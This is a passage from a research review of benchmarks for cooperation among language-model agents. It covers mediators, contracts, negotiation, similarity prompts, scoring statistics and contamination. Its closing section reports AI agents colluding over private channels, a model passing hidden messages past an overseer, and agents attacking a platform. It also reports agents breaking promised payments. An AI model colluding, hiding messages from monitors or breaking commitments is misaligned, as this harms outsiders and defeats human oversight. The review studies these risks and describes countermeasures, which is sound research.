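Many of the proposals were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegating a stable choice for everyone. In the Public Goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that contributing was never the worse move. Contracts for the Trust Game were harder to write. Claude's proposals worked 83% of the time, while those from the other models worked only 50% to 67% of the time.

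The group needs only one good proposal, and in most cases at least one won approval from every player. Players must still choose to delegate to a mediator, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do so even when delegating was the better choice. A contract made the last step simpler because the agent only had to pick the move with the higher payoff.

Both mechanisms also had an advantage they would lack in many real settings, because the program carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment at no cost and without mistakes. Repetition doesn't need an enforcer, though the players have to remember earlier rounds.

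### What happens when successful models spread

In the tables above, every model is equally common. But people may switch to models that earn more, so Tewolde and colleagues simulated a changing population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it earned more than average and shrank if it earned less.

Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 7% to 2% as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, dropped out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to between 99% and 100%. In the Public Goods game with repetition, it rose from 33% to 99%. Models that cooperated with each other earned more than those that didn't, and the weaker models dropped out.

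This is encouraging, but the simulation only changes the mix of six existing models. No new model can enter with a strategy for exploiting the others, though developers in a real market would have a reason to build such a model. CoopEval could not run the simulation for reputation because several models share each game and a model's results can't be broken down by pairing.

### CT-Bench: agents that negotiate contracts in words

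CoopEval's contracts consist of one number per move. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate richer contracts in a game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a 4 × 4 board from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the opposite corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and otherwise scores nothing.

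The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but they can break these promises. The 80 boards are of three types:

- On 20 **independent** boards, both players can reach the goal alone.
- On 20 **mutually dependent** boards, each player needs two chips from the other.
- On 40 **asymmetric** boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs Red's help.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves, with instructions to maximise their own score. These are the results without contracts, over all three types of board:

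| Model | Share of best joint score | Both reached the goal | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 95% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52% | 26% | 94% |

A player may miss a payment because it has run out of chips, so a missed payment isn't necessarily a betrayal. All the models date from 2025, and each except GPT-4.1 played every board only once per condition.

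On the asymmetric boards, no model ever produced a result in which both players scored more than they could have alone. This is a demanding standard. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six steps, which leaves it with 10 chips and a score of 70, while Blue scores 0. If each player pays for one of the other's moves and both finish in six steps, each scores 70. This is the highest possible joint score, but it doesn't count as a success for both because Red gains nothing. Only an uneven trade would count, such as Blue paying for two of Red's moves in return for one, which would give Red 75 and Blue 65. A zero on this measure can therefore mean that the talks failed or that Red was generous.

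Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- A **coded trading contract** lists the squares that each player will pay for, and the program makes the payments automatically.
- A **plain-language trading contract** consists of the negotiation itself, which another LLM rereads on each turn to decide whether a move is covered.
- A **points contract** transfers up to 20 points when a player reaches the goal.

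Coded trading contracts raised the average share of the best joint score from 77% to 89%. On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% without contracts, and 46% with plain-language contracts. Both types of contract begin with the same kind of negotiation, so the chance to talk beforehand can't explain the improvement with coded contracts.

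The plain-language and coded contracts each covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, but players needed help with two, so they still had to trade during the game. They agreed on only 0.7 further trades per game with plain-language contracts, compared with 1.4 with coded ones. When players declined a trade, they usually cited the contract as their reason, even though it didn't cover all the help they needed. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the players relied too heavily on what they had already agreed.

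On asymmetric boards, coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. Red had the stronger position but rarely used it, and 49% of these contracts assigned the same number of squares to each player. Points contracts were much less equal. In 39% of them on these boards, only one player received anything from the other. Red did particularly well from "take it or leave it" offers, which were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points. So whether the agents exploited a weaker partner depended partly on what the contract let them trade.

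### Telling an agent that its partner is similar

Contracts change the payoffs, but in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) changed only what an agent knew about its partner. They told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was, for instance, 70% similar to their own, and that this agent had received the same information. Each model then played CoopEval's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten trials at every similarity level from 0% to 100%.

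Whether this information should matter is controversial. Under causal decision theory, a player should ignore it, since cooperating doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Suppose both players are inclined to defect, which earns them 1 point each, and one considers cooperating instead. If the other player also switches with probability *b*, cooperating earns 2*b* points on average, which is more than 1 if *b* is above 50%.

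Most of the models behaved roughly as the second view suggests:

| Models | Response to higher stated similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but never at the highest levels |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
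| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every level, with a slow rise in cooperation |

When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit of having a cooperative partner by 3 points, the calculated threshold fell to 20%, and several models began cooperating at lower levels too. Cooperation was much harder in the three-player Public Goods game.

The models were less careful about where the similarity score came from. In one condition, the prompt stated that the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how an agent decides. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Someone could therefore exploit many of these agents by attaching a high similarity score to a partner that will defect.

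The researchers also calculated real similarity scores by comparing five models' answers to existing tests, then had the models play each other with those scores. The cooperation rate was 73% with scores from a test of moral judgement and 71% with scores from a personality test, but 2% with scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers differed widely. When the models judged their similarity themselves, the rates ranged from 40% to 80%.

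Calculated similarity looks closer to fourth place than to second among the mechanisms, although Kundu and colleagues rank the best of their calculated scores second, just above mediation. They compared similarity results from the Prisoner's Dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, CoopEval's models cooperated 77% of the time with repetition, 83% with mediation and 84% with contracts, all higher than the 73% for calculated similarity. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

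## What the tests share, where they differ and how to read a score

Popular leaderboards for language models hardly cover cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among the hundreds that these leaderboards tracked in April 2026. Anyone who wants to know how well models cooperate therefore has to compare separate papers, whose scores often measure different things.

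### The tests side by side

| Test | Type of game | Partner | Is talk needed? | What is scored | Strongest baseline | Runs | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Deliberation and reproductions | Mixed-motive, six parties | Mostly copies | Not to pass the base game | Whether the final deal passes | Proposer alone | Mostly 10 to 20 per condition | DeepSeek-R1 distillations (2025) |
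| LLM-Coordination | Pure coordination | Copies, trained programs, human proxies | No free talk allowed | Soups, cards, captures, escapes | Programs trained for the game | About 1 to 3 per setting | GPT-4o (2024) |
| The Collaboration Gap | Pure coordination | Copies, other models | Yes | Mazes solved | Same model with both half-maps | 100 per condition | GPT-5 (2025) |
| TERMS-Bench | Mixed-motive, price only | Scripted | No | Agent's share of the surplus | Simple 30% rule | 1,800 per agent | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
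| PieArena | Mixed-motive, one or more issues | Copies, other models, students | Not tested | Size of the pie, share of it | Pairs of students | 20 with a copy, 12 per rival and scenario | GPT-5.2 (2025) |
| Concordia contest | Mixed-motive, including social dilemmas | Copies, background players | Not tested | Agent's own returns | Ready-made rational agent | 14 scenarios | Gemma 2 9B (2024) |
| CoopEval | Social dilemmas | Copies, other models | No | Average payoff | Same game without extra rules | 3 per combination | GPT-5.2 (2025) |

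The last column shows that the scores come from models of different ages, which is a reason not to compare rows directly. The Concordia scores are for agents built on a small model from 2024, while the TERMS-Bench scores are for models from spring 2026. The table doesn't cover any newer models.

The tests also reward different behaviour. An agent does well in TERMS-Bench by taking more from its partner, which would earn it nothing in LLM-Coordination. In LLM-Deliberation, a barely acceptable deal counts as much as an excellent one. A model could therefore lead one of these tests and be mediocre in another.

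### Commitment and institutions get the least attention

The next table shows how far each test covers the four abilities that Dafoe and colleagues list. "Partly" means that the ability plays a role but the score doesn't isolate it.

| Test | Understanding | Communication | Commitment | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Deliberation | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| LLM-Coordination | Yes | Partly (hints) | No | No |
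| The Collaboration Gap | Partly | Yes | No | Partly (shared coordinates) |
| TERMS-Bench | Yes | Partly (reading tone) | No | No |
| PieArena | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Concordia contest | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| CoopEval | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

Every test requires some understanding of the other players, and most involve some communication. Five of the seven don't test commitment, meaning whether players keep their promises. In pure coordination games, there is little commitment to test, because partners share the same payoff and have no reason to break a promise. In LLM-Deliberation, TERMS-Bench and PieArena, the game ends when players reach a deal, so they have no chance to break it.

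Only CoopEval isolates commitment and institutions, but its program enforces every contract automatically, so agents never have to notice a breach, decide whether it was deliberate or give up some of their own payoff to punish it. Wyse and colleagues came closer to testing this with CT-Bench, where some models often failed to make the payments they had promised. A high score for closing deals is therefore poor evidence that an agent will honour them.

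### Would something simpler score as well?

A score means little unless the reader knows how well an agent could do without the skill being tested. In LLM-Deliberation, a proposer that heard from no other party reached a passing deal about as often as a full group did, and a rule that ignored the other parties' wishes reached unanimous agreement more often than GPT-4 did.

The right baseline depends on the claim. For a claim about joint gains, it may be an even split. In a bargaining task from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. One values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it values more, each scores 200, for the maximum total of 400. If they split both goods evenly, each scores 150, for a total of 300, or 75% of the maximum.

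Two open models from Meta reached agreement in at least 90% of their unstructured talks. But their deals were worth an average of 75% of the maximum for Llama 3.1 8B and 76% for Llama 4 Scout, about what they would have got by splitting everything in half without talking. This comparison is approximate because the values varied between games. When the agents had to follow a fixed message format, Llama 4 Scout's average rose to about 83%, which is better evidence that it found a useful trade.

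The code that runs a simulation can also produce agreement that looks like cooperation between the agents. Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of LLM agents spontaneously settle on a shared word when they earn points for matching. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the simulation's code cut each agent's list of words down to the last one that had matched, which would naturally lead the agent to use that word again.

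### Do rankings survive a change of partner, prompt or game?

A ranking is more convincing if the same models lead under different conditions. In TERMS-Bench, the ranking hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced artificial prices with real ones. In LLM-Deliberation, however, the ranking depended on the prompt, since GPT-3.5 would have beaten GPT-4 if both had used the full prompt.

Even a change in how common each partner is can reorder the models. In CoopEval's Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but it finished second from the bottom in the simulation where successful models spread. Its high payoff had depended partly on partners that became rare in the simulation. The first score was correct for the equal mix of models, but no single score describes how well a model plays with every mix of partners.

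The wording of a story can also affect the score. *Framing the Game* (2025) reports that changing the context around a Prisoner's Dilemma led to large but mostly predictable differences in how models played it. The researchers varied the context systematically by using a program to generate many short stories with the same structure. A cooperation rate averaged over such stories is more informative than one from a single story, especially if the paper also reports how much the rate varies between stories.

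### How many games are enough?

In tests by Pollo and colleagues, Mistral-Small passed the base game of LLM-Deliberation in 16 of 20 runs (80%) and GPT-4o mini in 11 of 20 (55%). With only 20 runs per model, much of that 25-point gap could be due to chance.

One way to see this is to calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

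[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives 0.75 ± 0.17, or 58% to 92%, for Mistral-Small and 34% to 74% for GPT-4o mini. The ranges overlap, but that doesn't rule out a difference, so the two results also need a direct comparison.

Mistral-Small had 16 successes and the other model had 11, for a total of 27 in 40 games. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur if the models were equally good and the successes were split between them by chance. The answer is about 18% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.18), so the result is not reliable evidence that Mistral-Small is better.

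The number of runs needed depends on the size of the real difference. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of getting a *p*-value below 0.05:

| Real success rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 80% and 55% | 60 |
| 80% and 70% | 310 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,130 |

With the same percentages in 40 runs per model, the *p*-value would already be about 0.03. But an evaluator should plan for about 60 runs per model, because the observed gap will often be smaller than the real one.

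Comparing many models also makes false differences more likely. Pollo and colleagues tested 14 models on the base game, which makes 91 pairs. Even if all 14 were equally good, up to four or five pairs could show a statistically significant difference by chance.

Running one game more times only shows which model is better at that game. On new game 3, GPT-4o mini passed 11 of 20 runs and Mistral-Small passed none. This gap is almost certainly real (*p* ≈ 0.0001), and it is in the opposite direction from the earlier one. An evaluator who wants to compare negotiating skill in general therefore needs different games as well as more runs.

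Extra runs also don't correct a mistake in the scoring. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an early version of the program that detected agreements found them in 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's unstructured talks. After the researchers fixed it and ran 30 new talks, the rate was 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements in a format the program didn't recognise, which brings the rate to about 97%. Some of the rise from 70% to 90% may be chance, because those figures come from separate runs. The last correction doesn't have this problem because it rescored the same talks, and anyone with the transcripts could make a similar one.

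### Was the agent told to cooperate?

The instructions can affect a score almost as much as the choice of model. When Pollo and colleagues told every agent in LLM-Deliberation to be greedy instead of cooperative, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 85% to 15%. Under the cooperative prompt, the best of their 14 models succeeded 95% of the time and the worst 10%.

The 85% is therefore better evidence of ability than of disposition. CoopEval has the opposite limitation, because its prompts tell agents to maximise their own points.

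Models don't always follow these instructions, however. In the tests by Yadav and colleagues, o3 often withheld information despite being told to cooperate, so a failure under that instruction doesn't prove a lack of skill. GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to the greedy instruction, which makes its scores harder to interpret in either condition.

I would trust a claim about a model's disposition more if the model had played the same game when told to cooperate, when told to maximise its own score, and when given no goal. Behaviour that persists across all three conditions is more likely to come from the model than from the prompt. As far as I can tell, none of the main tests reports this full comparison.

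### Who received the gain?

A high total score can hide a low score for one party. To check for this in LLM-Deliberation, Pollo and colleagues added three measures from welfare economics: the sum of the parties' scores, the lowest score, and the product of all the scores, which falls sharply if any party gets very little. The three measures mostly rose and fell together, so Pollo and colleagues saw no sign that groups were succeeding at one party's expense.

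Raw scores can still mislead, as two of the Aberdeen deals show. The deals differ only in compensation for neighbouring cities, which is £100 million in GPT-4's offer and £300 million in the other.

| Measure | GPT-4's offer | With £300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 391 | 398 |
| Worst-off party's points | 35 | 47 |
| Total gain over the parties' thresholds | 110 | 117 |
| Smallest gain over a threshold | 2 | −8 |
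| Result | passes | fails |

The second deal looks better on the first three measures. But it leaves Eventix eight points below its threshold, the lowest score it would accept, so Eventix would do better to walk away. Only the smallest gain any party makes over its threshold shows this. It is also a fairer measure of who is worst off, because the parties' thresholds are very different.

Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this problem in PieArena by counting only gains over each party's BATNA and by separately reporting two figures a reader needs, the total gain and each party's share.

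Group results can also hide differences in how individuals behaved. In an auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The winner paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which no bidder can gain by misstating its value. With both models tested, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the models would get equal scores if judged only on who got the item. But Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B bid its true value only once.

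### Had the model met the game before?

A model's training data may include the tests themselves, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that the data may also contain blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of solutions, or paraphrases that keep a problem's structure but change its wording. This is a particular concern for negotiation tests because LLM-Deliberation and PieArena both adapt classroom exercises.

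Researchers disagree about how easily they can avoid contamination. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that its games don't have this problem because the researchers wrote the payoffs and prompts by hand. That rules out a memorised answer to those exact questions, but a model could still recognise the type of game and recall what textbooks recommend.

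Barrie and Törnberg found evidence of such recognition. They gave 14 models the rules of the word-matching game, in which two players gain 100 points for making the same choice and lose 50 for making different ones. They asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and knew to repeat a successful choice, but they were worse at predicting that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing the words with odd symbols would hide the structure.

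Their experiment doesn't show that the models rely on this knowledge while playing. Asking whether a game resembles a theory prompts a model to look for a resemblance, and a person who had studied economics would probably give the same answers. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached the outcome predicted by theory more often than others.

A model that knows a theory may not play by it, either. In the supply-chain game, Liang and Xu found that agents recognised the structure of the problem but fell back on rules of thumb. Buyers who spoke first asked for close to the best quantities, about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, but sellers who spoke first settled for the average.

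Whether contamination matters depends on what the score is used to show. A company that wants a competent negotiator may not care if the model learned to trade concessions from a textbook, as PieArena's students did. Contamination matters a great deal for claims that agents invented a convention themselves or can handle a situation unlike any in their training data. Tewolde and colleagues note that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspect this could be because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

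Zhu and colleagues argue that live negotiation is harder to game than an exam because the outcome depends on both parties, so there is no fixed answer to memorise. This helps, but a model can still rely on familiar scenarios and strategies. A stricter test would change the payoffs so that the textbook strategy fails, then check whether the agent adapts.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

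More cooperation within a group can be worse for people outside it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes collusion as, in general, secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Its main example is the German petrol market, where stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. The algorithms were much simpler than LLMs, and the evidence strongly suggests that they learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

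Cooperation can closely resemble collusion, as it does in CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers earn the most together if both name the highest price. The benchmark counts this as full cooperation, which is correct within the game because the payoffs don't include customers. In a real market, customers would pay the higher prices. Repeated meetings, which helped models cooperate in CoopEval, can also help sellers sustain a cartel, since each can punish the other for cutting prices.

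*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a similar conflict in a game called Cleanup. Four agents collect apples, and more apples grow if somebody cleans the river. An agent can "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps. Two colluders agree not to zap each other and can leave the cleaning to the other two. To do this well, they need to keep a promise and divide up work, the same skills a cooperation test would reward.

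In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in teams whose members were all supposed to work towards one goal, such as scheduling meetings or assigning software tasks. They measured how well two agents did compared with the rest of their team, with and without a private channel between the two. The pair's advantage was larger with the channel for 11 of 19 models, even though nobody had told the agents to favour each other. When the prompt told them to, it was larger for 15.

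The figure of 11 is weak evidence by itself, because the advantage would rise for about half the models by chance even if the private channel had no effect. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel. In one published message, an agent without a collusive prompt claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another so they don't duplicate work. That would be good teamwork in most of the tests above.

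The agents' messages weren't a reliable guide to their actions. When agents weren't prompted to collude, an LLM judge gave clearly higher collusion ratings to the conversations of only 2 of the 19 models, although more than 2 showed an advantage in their actions. Other agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose harmless actions. An evaluator therefore has to check both messages and actions.

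Collusion also matters for AI safety because some methods for controlling AI systems use one model to check another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such checks may fail if the models learn to work together. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing hidden messages to another model without being noticed by an equally capable overseer, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Nakamura and colleagues cite a more recent case, in which OpenAI agents used a message board while attacking the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents.

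Some countermeasures leave useful cooperation intact. Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims before others acted on them each reduced collusion significantly. They also recommend closer monitoring of agents that control shared resources. In their hospital simulation, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their hidden aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments.
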